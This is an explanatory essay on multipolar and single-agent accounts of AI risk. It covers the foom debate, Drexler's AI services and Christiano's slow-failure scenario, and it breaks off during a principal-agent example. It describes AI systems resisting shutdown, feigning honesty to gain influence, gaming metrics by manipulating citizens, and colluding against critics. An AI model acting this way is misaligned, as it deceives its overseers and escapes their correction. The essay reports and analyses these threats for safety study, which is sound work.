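# The return of multipolar and economic-competition accounts of AI risk after 2019

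## Rival pictures of superintelligence before 2019

Superintelligence usually means a machine intelligence that far outperforms people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Writers who think it dangerous have long disagreed about how. Some expect a single system to pull ahead of everyone else and take control. Others expect many systems, firms and states to compete, and people to lose their place as the competitors need them less and less. The first picture dominated discussion of AI risk from the mid-2000s until the late 2010s. The second is older, and it returned from 2019 onward in the work of the engineer Eric Drexler and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and in writing on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

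The two pictures are usually called "unipolar" and "multipolar". In a 2015 grant proposal, the economist Robin Hanson defined a unipolar scenario as one in which a single actor or tight coalition dominates what happens, and a multipolar scenario as one in which many independent actors have influence.

A third word, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition doesn't require the agency to be good, so a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton can also contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal state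 does now.

### One system takes over

The single-agent picture starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this into a theory of how AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts that contain much of this theory.

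Unlike a person, a program can in principle rewrite its own source code. Once it is good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved version is a better AI researcher and can improve itself further. Haggstrom (2013), summarising the scenario for outsiders, wrote that this might take weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky called the event "foom". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he explained that the word meant a system "way the hell smarter than anything else around" that could quickly produce technologies that would take people decades.

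Yudkowsky supported the theory with a reading of natural history. Natural selection built cats and brains, but they almost never improved natural selection in return. Science has built on itself for centuries, while the brain that does the science has stayed the same. In both cases, a more or less fixed process produced better and better results. The rare innovations that improved the process itself, such as sexual recombination and writing, opened new epochs. A program that could redesign itself completely would have no fixed part left. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If it is pushed at constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's progress to stay flat if its ability was below the threshold for useful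 self-improvement, and to run away if it was above it.

What such a system would do depends on its goals. In Yudkowsky's default case, researchers who only shallowly understand the system build it. Its values drift as it clumsily modifies itself, then become permanent once it has learned to protect them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the picture its best-known form. A project that gets far enough ahead gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world completely. The system then pursues its final goal. Almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, so people can lose everything even if it does not aim to harm them.

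### Older pictures with many powers

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly about molecular machinery, especially the assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself. Drexler expected states and firms to race for assemblers, and feared both accidents, including the runaway replicators known as "grey goo", and deliberate use by governments. He treated AI chiefly as an engineering tool that would automate design and so shorten the race. He thought ordinary people could gain enormous material wealth, but also that a state that no longer needed workers could discard them. The book also allowed for a unipolar outcome, and Bostrom later cited it for the idea that a breakthrough in nanotechnology could give one agency a decisive lead.

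Hanson's scenario began with a 1994 article, "If Uploads Come First", and grew into the book *The Age of Em* (2016). An emulation, or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* summarises the scenario. Hanson thought AI written from scratch was too hard to arrive first, and expected that within a century or so people would scan brains finely enough to run them on computers. Firms could then copy their best worker a thousand times, which would push wages down to the cost of the hardware. Firms and clans of copies descended from the same person would hold power. Biological humans would live outside the main economy as its very rich patrons. Hanson guessed that the analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent in any case.

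In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec described companies that replace their staff, and eventually their managers, with machines. Companies that keep slower human labour lose business to their competitors. On Earth, human law and taxes restrain the companies, and the taxes support the whole population in a kind of lifelong retirement. Machines that move into space escape those limits and evolve freely. Moravec expected them to supersede humanity in the end, but he did not mean this as a warning because he thought of them as humanity's children.

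| Picture | Who holds power | What drives change | What becomes of ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent (Yudkowsky; Bostrom 2014) | One self-improving system | Each improvement speeds the next | Their fate depends on the system's goal |
| Drexler (1986) | States and firms with assemblers | Self-copying machinery and automated design | Great wealth, or danger from states that do not need them |
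| Hanson (1994, 2016) | Firms and clans of copied minds | Cheap copying and competition for work | Rich owners at the edge of the economy |
| Moravec (1988, 1999) | Automated companies, under human law on Earth | Competition between companies | Retirement paid for by taxing the companies |

### The 2008 debate

Through November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about whether one project would pull far ahead of all the others or the gains would spread across an economy. Both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking one day. The motion for their live debate in 2011, given in full in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs.

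Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. It asks investors for money to keep improving them in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools, and whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Although Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones build up across a big community of makers and users.

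Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart's computer mouse "flabbergasting". His whole case rested on a feedback loop in which a mind improves its own ability to invent, but Engelbart's tools left the inventors' own minds unchanged.

Much of the debate that followed was about precedents. Hanson counted three great accelerations in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. By Hanson's account, farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from industrialising early but did not take over the world. Hanson thought leads had shrunk because information leaked more easily and competitors shared more standards. Yudkowsky preferred to compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds. In 2011 he added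 that AI projects were less like firms in an economy than like species, which share genes only among their own members. The projects wrote most of their own code and borrowed little from each other beyond published libraries.

The historical precedents, two on one side and three on the other, could not settle the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Their more productive disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky held that it is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights, which a small team might find and keep to itself. Hanson held that it is mostly content, a large stock of particular tools and knowledge, and he still held this view eleven years later in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A large private lead is at least possible if Yudkowsky is right, but not if Hanson is, because nobody could accumulate enough tools and knowledge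 alone.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast an AI could grow. Hanson estimated that a system going from insignificance to world domination in a week would need to multiply its capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, far more than growth economists or most AI researchers would predict. He complained that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered that his argument did not depend on the growth happening within a week. He said the AI might take some years to reach the critical point, then need two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, and improve further after that. A foom lasting two years, he wrote, "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the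 world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done.

That exchange shows that the single-agent picture rests much more on secrecy than on speed as such. Hanson never called the scenario impossible, and in 2011 he told the audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody ought to be working on it.

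### Less prominent, never absent

After 2008 the single-agent picture drew most of the attention, at least among people who worked on AI risk full time, probably in part for a practical reason. As Hanson explained to AI Impacts, if AI appears suddenly in one place, people can only influence it beforehand, and since nobody knows when it will appear, they have to start now. There is no such deadline if a competitive economy of machines develops in plain view.

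Hanson's 2015 grant proposal suggests that few people were still working on multipolar scenarios. He asked the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, to support a three-year study of a multipolar world in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software. He wrote that nobody had deliberately funded the earlier work on emulations, and that he knew of no one else inclined to take up the new project. This is weak evidence about the whole field, because grant applicants have reason to stress neglect. A later budget, addressed to the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the cost at $264,525.

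Competitive pictures of superintelligence never disappeared in the years before 2019. The clearest evidence is the work of Bostrom, the person most associated with the single-agent picture. *Existential Risks*, his 2002 paper, classified the ways humanity might lose its future. These included a takeover by a badly programmed superintelligence and a slow "whimper" in which evolution erodes the things people value. The paper devoted an appendix to the whimper, with an argument in eleven steps.

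Bostrom's argument starts from the speed of reproduction. Human evolution is slow because human generations are long, whereas uploads (another word for emulations) and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost at once. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones, so agents who spend part of their resources on unproductive "hobbies" will compete at a disadvantage. If property rights hold almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they have but own a shrinking share of a growing economy. If property rights fail, more efficient competitors take the hobbyists' resources and the hobbyists die out. A society could tax everyone else to subsidise its hobbyists, but rival societies without such a subsidy would outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the only way to avoid these outcomes might be a singleton.

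In this early work, the singleton is both a cure for competition and a possible catastrophe. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described two scenarios of where competition could lead. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads buy more and more of their mental functions from specialist suppliers, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their personal lives, until the economy contains a great deal of intelligence but no one who is conscious. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive labour. Bostrom did not predict either outcome, but claimed that nothing we know rules them out.

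*Superintelligence* itself has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, which compares workers facing cheap machine labour with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The chapter also returns to the outsourcers of 2004 and discusses whether a multipolar world would last, since one power might win a later round of competition or all of them might unite by treaty. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, Raemon and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios*, still refers readers to the book. Also in 2014, the essayist Brian Tomasik wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that the most likely course was a "soft takeoff" in which many sectors of society adjust together.

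By 2018 the main advocate of gradual change was Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, whose post "Takeoff Speeds" revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over from Hanson partly because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made Hanson's version seem less relevant.

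### Number, speed and alignment

When these camps argue, they often conflate the questions of how many powers there will be, how fast change will come, and whether the AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their builders or users would reject.

One of Hanson's first posts in his debate with Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which the winner of a technological race ends up far ahead. He called them "Friendliness Factors", as though a dominant competitor were by definition unfriendly. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than every other could be perfectly friendly if it did not kill people or give them orders, and Hanson reworded the post. But Hanson also had a separate objection to concentrated power, arguing that many people would regard an attempt to build a world-ruling AI as an act of war, however benevolent its designers.

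The speed of change also doesn't determine the number of powers. Hanson expected the emulation economy to double in about a month, compared with about fifteen years for today's economy, and to contain a great many powers. A singleton could form slowly, through treaties or because cultures gradually converge on the same values. The choice of technology doesn't determine the number either. Hanson's economy contains many emulations, but Bostrom's 2002 list includes a single upload that enhances itself, leaves everyone else behind and prevents anyone from following.

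People most often miss the last distinction, between how many systems there are and whether they are aligned. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", every module does exactly the job its customer paid for, and no system deceives anyone or seizes anything. Each purchase makes sense to the upload making it, because uploads that keep doing their own arithmetic fall behind.

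## Drexler's AI services: general intelligence without a general agent

In 2004, Bostrom warned of an economy of specialist programs, each doing one job for a paying customer. Fifteen years later, Eric Drexler described a similar arrangement, but thought it the likelier and safer route to superintelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) collects forty short essays that he had circulated since December 2016, mostly in answer to arguments among AI safety researchers. By 2019 he worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

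Drexler challenged the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, by which he meant a single opaque system that acts in the world, pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. He thought people had unconsciously borrowed this idea from biology, where intelligence always comes in individuals that learn from their own experience and try to stay alive. Companies in 2019 were selling AI that translated text, recognised faces and searched the web. Drexler called such systems "services". In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service as a system that performs some task and delivers a limited result using limited time and resources.

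### The argument in five steps

1. AI research and development consists of separate technical tasks, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and searching for better network architectures. None of these tasks calls for competence at everything.
2. People do these tasks now. If AI can eventually do any task that people do, it can do these too.
3. As AI takes over more of the tasks, better AI speeds up the development of better AI. This is recursive improvement, and its pace has no obvious limit.
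4. One of the things developers do is build a new system for a new purpose. A collection of services that includes the service of developing new services can therefore grow to cover any task, which is what general intelligence amounts to.
5. So nobody needs a self-modifying agent to get either the rapid improvement or the general ability.

The third step already had some evidence. By 2017 researchers were using machine learning to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected them to keep doing so for some time. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had dismissed Engelbart's tools because they left the inventors' own minds unchanged. Drexler's loop does change how inventing is done, since programs do more and more of it, but the loop runs across many programs. One service finds a better training method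 and another uses it to build a third, without any of them changing its own code. Drexler could therefore accept an intelligence explosion and still reject the idea that one mind would become far more capable than the rest.

The fourth step is partly a matter of definition. Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means the same as "general" in AGI. Under that definition, an agent cannot do anything that the full set of services cannot. Most of his critics went on to ask whether, in practice, a collection of limited systems can work together as well as one integrated system.

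Drexler supported the last step by arguing that enclosing a process in a single agent doesn't make it simpler. A self-improving agent would have to contain everything that an automated AI laboratory contains, all within one autonomous system. In the usual takeover stories, the machine becomes good at improving algorithms before it becomes good at conquest. Its developers would have access to the first skill earlier and could use it to speed up ordinary research. By the time anyone could build the agent, the services would already be doing its work. Drexler was both describing where AI was heading and recommending that it stay on that path.

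### One request, from order to upgrade

Suppose a hospital wants to give patients their discharge instructions in a language that no existing product handles well. In Drexler's model, one service finds out from the staff what they need and which errors would be dangerous. Another suggests designs, and a third assembles the training text, reuses some tested components and trains the new system. Separate critic services then look for mistakes. Another model checks the proposal for anything the staff would object to. It predicts what people would approve of, based on training on the enormous written record of people judging one another's actions. The hospital decides whether to go ahead. After release, a monitoring service collects corrections from every hospital that uses the product, and the developers' services use them to train the next version.

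A machine translator only turns one piece of text into another, but it might need to know a great deal about medicine, family life and idiom. Drexler pointed to a Google network with 278 million parameters that translated between twelve pairs of languages almost as well as networks built for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network, whatever their language. He concluded that very broad knowledge can serve a very narrow task. Drexler also argued that developers who optimise a translator for quality and cost will strip out any computation that doesn't help with translation, and that components built this way will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Google didn't need a formal definition of translation, because the training data and the measure of success defined the task well enough.

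A request for a design is harder, because someone will build the result. Drexler split such work into searching for possible designs, criticising them, and presenting people with options to choose from, along with their likely costs and risks. An adviser that developers reward for good outcomes might learn to manipulate its clients into accepting its advice. Drexler thought developers could avoid this by having it forecast the results of each option instead. But he conceded that competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

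### Three distinctions

The first distinction is between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, but we call an expert intelligent because of what he can already do, and he would still be an expert if he lost the ability to form new memories. Drexler noted that software developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that doesn't change. A thousand self-driving cars can pool their experience in one training centre, gathering it a thousand times as fast as one car would, and no car has to learn on the road. A system can therefore be very capable without changing in ways nobody has checked.

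Drexler also separated bounded tasks from open-ended goals. He accepted Bostrom's warning that AI systems might gather resources and resist shutdown if their goals concerned the indefinite future, but not if their tasks had a definite end. He drew on Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating this page cheaply within a second, and a translator that paused to seize more computers would be worse at its job.

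Last, a system of rational agents need not act like one large rational agent, though many people in AI safety assumed it would. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a "utility function", which assigns a number to each possible outcome. A group of such agents can fail to meet those conditions. Suppose three services vote on options A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B. By majority the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function can represent these circular preferences. Drexler added that a customer can consult one service and then ask its rival for a second opinion, which nobody can do with a single agent.

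One worry is that the services might collude. Drexler answered that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers can instead use many dissimilar critics that judge one case at a time, any one of which can expose a deception. Fixed programs that keep no memory between cases also can't negotiate. These are good reasons to think people could prevent collusion, but they depend on developers using dissimilar systems. A company that used copies of one model as designer, critic and judge would lose much of the protection.

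### The dangers Drexler listed

Drexler thought superintelligence could still be harmful, and he titled one section "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Services that can build anything can build dangerous agents, and he thought that someone would probably use them to do so unless others actively prevented it, since many people dream of building AGI. Criminals and hostile governments could use the services too. Legitimate uses could disrupt employment, privacy and the military balance. Companies could make enjoyable but harmful products, as some already did with addictive games. Drexler also saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and services connected to one another might begin to behave like an agent even if no one had designed them to.

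Drexler hoped that superintelligent services for security and surveillance would exist before dangerous agents did, and could contain them. He also warned that automated research might bring ordinary dangers, such as economic disruption, sooner than people expected.

Two passages bear directly on later multipolar accounts. In one, Drexler observed that the global economy already tends towards self-preservation, better technology and more resources, although no single mind directs it. He called these tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light, to distinguish them from an agent's intentions. In the other, he wrote that "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations" could create enormous risks. He didn't develop either idea very far. He argued that competition would push people to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI, in markets and on battlefields.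 But he thought they had much less reason to give up strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed and people can judge the advice they receive.

Drexler thought automated research was compatible with strong centralisation, so one company or government might own every service. He did not claim that power would be widely spread. His model concerns the form AI takes, and it is multipolar only if many different actors control the services.

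### Would integrated agents win?

Most of the early critics accepted much of this. Shah thought collections of services would come before AGI agents, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, broadly agreed. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) wrote that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do them all. He doubted that the arrangement would last, because powerful services would each be hard to make safe, and a combination of weak ones would struggle to compete with a unified agent.

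Ngo's main reason was that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that unified systems might have internal parts, but thought that parts shaped freely by training would outcompete parts that people define and understand. If the freely shaped parts counted as services, so would each lobe of the human brain. Ngo added that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so it would probably be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system.

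Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained "end to end", from raw input to final output, had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. He expected the same to happen with AI services once there was enough computing power. Drexler answered that a general ability covers many tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, so developers would still do best to combine well-focused skills. Both could be right for a while. Shah later suggested that people would use structured systems for the hardest tasks of the day, then replace them with integrated ones as data and computing power grew, while building new structured systems for still harder tasks. On that view, there would always be some separate services, but any particular group of them could eventually be merged into one system.

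Shah also thought the distinction between learning and competence missed what worried people about trained agents. A released system may go on learning while people use it, or use an external memory to make plans that its developers never trained it to make. Scott Alexander, reviewing the report on Slate Star Codex, similarly suggested that to perform well, AI might eventually need to decide constantly where to look and what to find out next, as animals and people do. He also wondered whether training in simulated worlds, which resembles evolution, would produce agents more easily than services. Some jobs, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense. Drexler agreed that such work might need quite different architectures, with broad models of the world and the ability to learn while working, but still counted it as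 a service. Alexander wasn't sure Drexler was right, and expected eventual pressure to build agents because they would be more effective.

People might not stay in charge of the services. Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can improve neither the strategy that one AI proposes nor the way another carries it out. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. This is a large concession, because it means that ordinary commercial pressure could turn a set of safe services into the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid, even if nobody set out to build one.

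In *Drexler on AI Risk*, the blogger Peter McCluskey (2019) tried to estimate the strength of that pressure from an example. An agent told to cure cancer might choose a solution that people would hate, such as uploading the patients' minds. Under Drexler's approach, people would break the problem into smaller goals, with AI's help, and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours to months. He thought most people would accept this, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling". A large, cautious company might well wait, but a poorly funded start-up might take the risk. Drexler's estimate that existing supercomputers matched the brain's raw computing power suggested that many groups could soon afford to try. McCluskey was about 50 per cent confident that AI services and normal vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

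In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked what would stop people from using the services to build an agent as soon as they could, before the defences were ready. Shah replied that current methods produced systems with short horizons, and that linking them wouldn't create a long-term goal. One service could spend an hour writing a plan and another could carry out the next step, without either having a goal beyond its own task. Wei Dai objected that a planner asked how to cure cancer might produce a plan that involved deceiving people or killing everyone, and the second service would carry it out. Shah conceded that dangerous subgoals could appear in the plan, although he thought they would be easier to find there than inside an agent. This seems right, but it makes safety depend on someone reading the plan. Shah and Wei Dai agreed that Drexler's arguments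 on this point weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

Ngo thought technical researchers should mostly study agents even if services came first, though he was less sure of this than of his other claims. He reasoned that cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. This calculation assumes that agents are far more dangerous than services.

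### Hanson on lumps

Robin Hanson, the report's most sympathetic early reader, compared Drexler's case with his own side of the 2008 debate in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He had argued then that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning concentrated in a few big leaps. Drexler argued that tasks aren't lumpy either, and that useful work can be divided into pieces small enough that no piece is worth conquering the world for.

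Hanson's 2008 claim that innovation comes in small steps and Drexler's claim that narrow services can do the work of a general agent are independent, so proving one wouldn't prove the other. If innovation comes in small steps but tasks can't be divided among narrow services, many rival companies might each own a powerful general agent. If tasks can be divided but innovation comes in large jumps, one company might make a great discovery and use it to run thousands of narrow services.

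Hanson thought the critics were repeating an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge. Economists have since studied why firms make some things and buy others, and found that a firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its central decisions and what it can't easily specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller firms are usually more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson accused people in AI risk of treating this experience as irrelevant because they imagined AI as "a glorious new shiny unified thing". If large AI firms are the danger, he wrote, governments should remove the rules that favour large firms, such as taxes on trade between companies that don't apply to trade within them.

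The analogy is useful because it suggests looking for lumps in work that is hard to specify in advance and needs constant coordination. Ngo's essay fits that description rather well. Firms also differ from software because merged companies still have to manage employees with separate brains, while a network trained on two tasks may use what it learns from one to do the other. How often that happens is a question for engineers. McCluskey proposed testing Drexler's claim about modularity by counting the separately trained components in a self-driving car. He expected more than ten if Drexler was right and fewer if Drexler was wrong, but a quick search didn't turn up the answer.

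### From assemblers to services

Drexler had made a similar move before. *Engines of Creation* described self-copying assemblers, but he later recommended factories in which no single machine can reproduce, although the factories can still make parts for better factories. McCluskey noticed that the 2019 report similarly takes the "self" out of recursive self-improvement, and Ngo saw the same parallel. Hanson traced the services idea to work on markets inside computers that Drexler published with Mark Miller in 1988.

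Drexler keeps much of his older picture in the 2019 report. Capability is spread through a system of production that many firms and states could own, automated design drives growth, and the machinery can make almost anything, including better machinery. He drops the replicators and the fear of grey goo. Harm now comes mostly from how people use the services or how the services interact. His 1986 fear that a state might discard the workers it no longer needed has also faded, and employment is one item in a short list of things AI could disrupt.

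McCluskey pointed out that AI is in one respect a harder case than nanotechnology. Nanotechnology developers had little to gain from self-copying machines, so the safer design was also the convenient one. It is much less clear that AI developers would lose nothing by giving up agents.

### Agencies and agent economies

By 2023 a single large language model could translate, program and do much else. Drexler judged that his model had held up well in the abstract, which the researcher Matthew Barnett disputed. In *The Open Agency Model*, published that February, Drexler restated the idea for systems of this kind. By "agency" he meant an organisation in which some AI systems propose plans, different ones criticise them, people choose, and other systems carry out the steps and report back. The systems are now separated mainly by role. A model may be able to do almost anything, but it gets a limited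 job, and other systems check its work. This answers part of Shah's objection, since it no longer matters much if one integrated network beats a set of narrow ones. Ngo's point about the redundant executive still stands, because a company can remove the people from an agency more easily than it can redesign a network.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind also described AI as distributed across many systems, but they were less confident that anyone would design the arrangement. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues considered what happens when AI agents trade and coordinate faster than people can supervise. They classified such economies by whether people build them deliberately or they emerge on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They thought the world was heading for a vast,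 unplanned and highly permeable agent economy, in which a failure among the agents could spread to everyone else. They suggested auctions to share out resources fairly, and markets organised around a common mission.

Later that year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. They called this "patchwork AGI". Most safety research aims to make individual systems safe because it assumes that general intelligence will arrive in one of them.

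This is close to the fourth step of Drexler's argument, but his services do a bounded job on request and then stop, whereas DeepMind's agents use tools, make deals and delegate work to each other. The main problem here is one that Drexler left for further study: connected systems might start to behave in ways nobody intended. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this, so Tomašev and colleagues proposed testing and governing the market as a whole, with records that auditors can inspect, reputations that agents can lose, and barriers between the agents' economy and the human one.

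## Christiano's slow failure and Hanson's objection

In March 2019, a month after Hanson reviewed Drexler's report, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described how a world full of useful AI systems might still end in disaster. Christiano expected people to use AI widely across business and government before any disaster, and he described two problems that would grow as its use spread, though he did not claim that either was new. He thought the usual image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else was probably wrong.

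### Getting what you measure

Christiano argued that machine learning would make people far better at pursuing goals they can measure quickly, and so widen the gap between how well they pursue those goals and how well they pursue others. For example, a political campaign can try many messages on a voter, Bob, and see which ones get him to vote for Alice. Trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because there is no result to learn from. To judge that, someone has to understand why the vote would be good.

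One of Christiano's examples was law enforcement. Suppose a city wants less crime. It can't observe all crime, so it rewards its police department for fewer complaints and for residents who report feeling safe. AI systems help plan patrols and deal with the public. At first this works, because preventing crime is the easiest way to reduce complaints. When those gains run out, the systems start to hide failures, discourage people from complaining, or persuade them that they are safe, because doing so is now easier. The city notices and adds an outside audit, which helps for a while. Eventually the department becomes so complicated that officials need AI to design the audits too, and they train that AI on something else they can measure, such as how few scandals come to light. Christiano thought this would end in a false sense of security, maintained by manipulating and coercing citizens, while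 all the city's measures of safety improved.

Christiano expected the same to happen to companies steered by profit and to laws written to look effective. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over where society was going. He called this "going out with a whimper".

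Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments for AI risk, pointed out that since the industrial revolution societies have relied on more and more proxy measures and pursued them harder, yet life has improved. But throughout that time people could recognise a bad measure and replace it. Christiano claims that they will lose this ability, so two centuries in which they had it are only weak evidence against him.

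### Systems that seek influence

The other problem the essay describes starts in training. Developers search through an enormous number of possible programs and keep those that perform well. If the search finds a program that seeks influence, for whatever reason, that program will perform well in order to be given a role with influence. The developers can't tell it from a program that is only trying to do the work. If they favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence.

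Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking would appear. Many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, and few of them match what its developers intended, which suggests that influence-seekers would be common. But training changes programs gradually, so a program might learn roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from scheming. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost always, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

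Early on, such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. There might be small disasters, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. The great danger would come once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, which Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". He expected such a failure during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems would stop behaving as intended and make the crisis worse, pushing others into conditions they never met in training. The influence-seekers would then have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. There might also be no visible disaster, and generals might one day give an order and find that the army ignores it.

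Drexler had hoped that building AI from separate, well-understood services would prevent this. Christiano agreed that it might stop influence-seekers from arising, but he thought that once they existed, a messy economy of many systems would only give them more opportunities.

Like the competitive accounts, his describes a gradual process involving many systems, but misaligned AI still does the damage. In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers", every module does the job its customer bought, whereas Christiano's police systems don't provide the safety the city wanted, and his influence-seekers only pretend to share anyone's aims. A later reviewer described the second half of Christiano's essay as a piecemeal, society-wide version of the "treacherous turn", the moment when an apparently obedient AI turns on its makers. The account also doesn't depend on there being many powers. Christiano expected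 the same problems to occur inside a single laboratory if progress were fast enough.

### Hanson's objection from economics

Hanson answered in April with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), arguing that Christiano's slow failure didn't fit what economists know about delegation. He had earlier used the economics of growth to argue against Yudkowsky's account of a sudden takeover.

Principal-agent theory is the study of what happens when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent has its own interests, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. An "agency rent" is whatever the agent gets beyond the minimum needed to make it do the job. Hanson used "agency failure" more broadly, for any case in which a difficult relationship gives the principal less of what it wants.

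Suppose a project is worth $100 to its owner if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 per cent of the time if he doesn't, and working hard costs him the equivalent of $10. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him $10 for the effort and expect to keep $70. If she sees only the result, she has to offer a bonus *b* for success that makes the effort worth his while:

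0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, so *b* ≥ 25.

With a $25 bonus, the manager expects to earn $20 for work that costs him $10. The other $10 is his agency rent, and the owner expects to keep $60. He earns this rent only because she cannot punish him. If she could pay him $15 for success and fine him $10 for failure, he would have the same incentive to work and would earn no rent.

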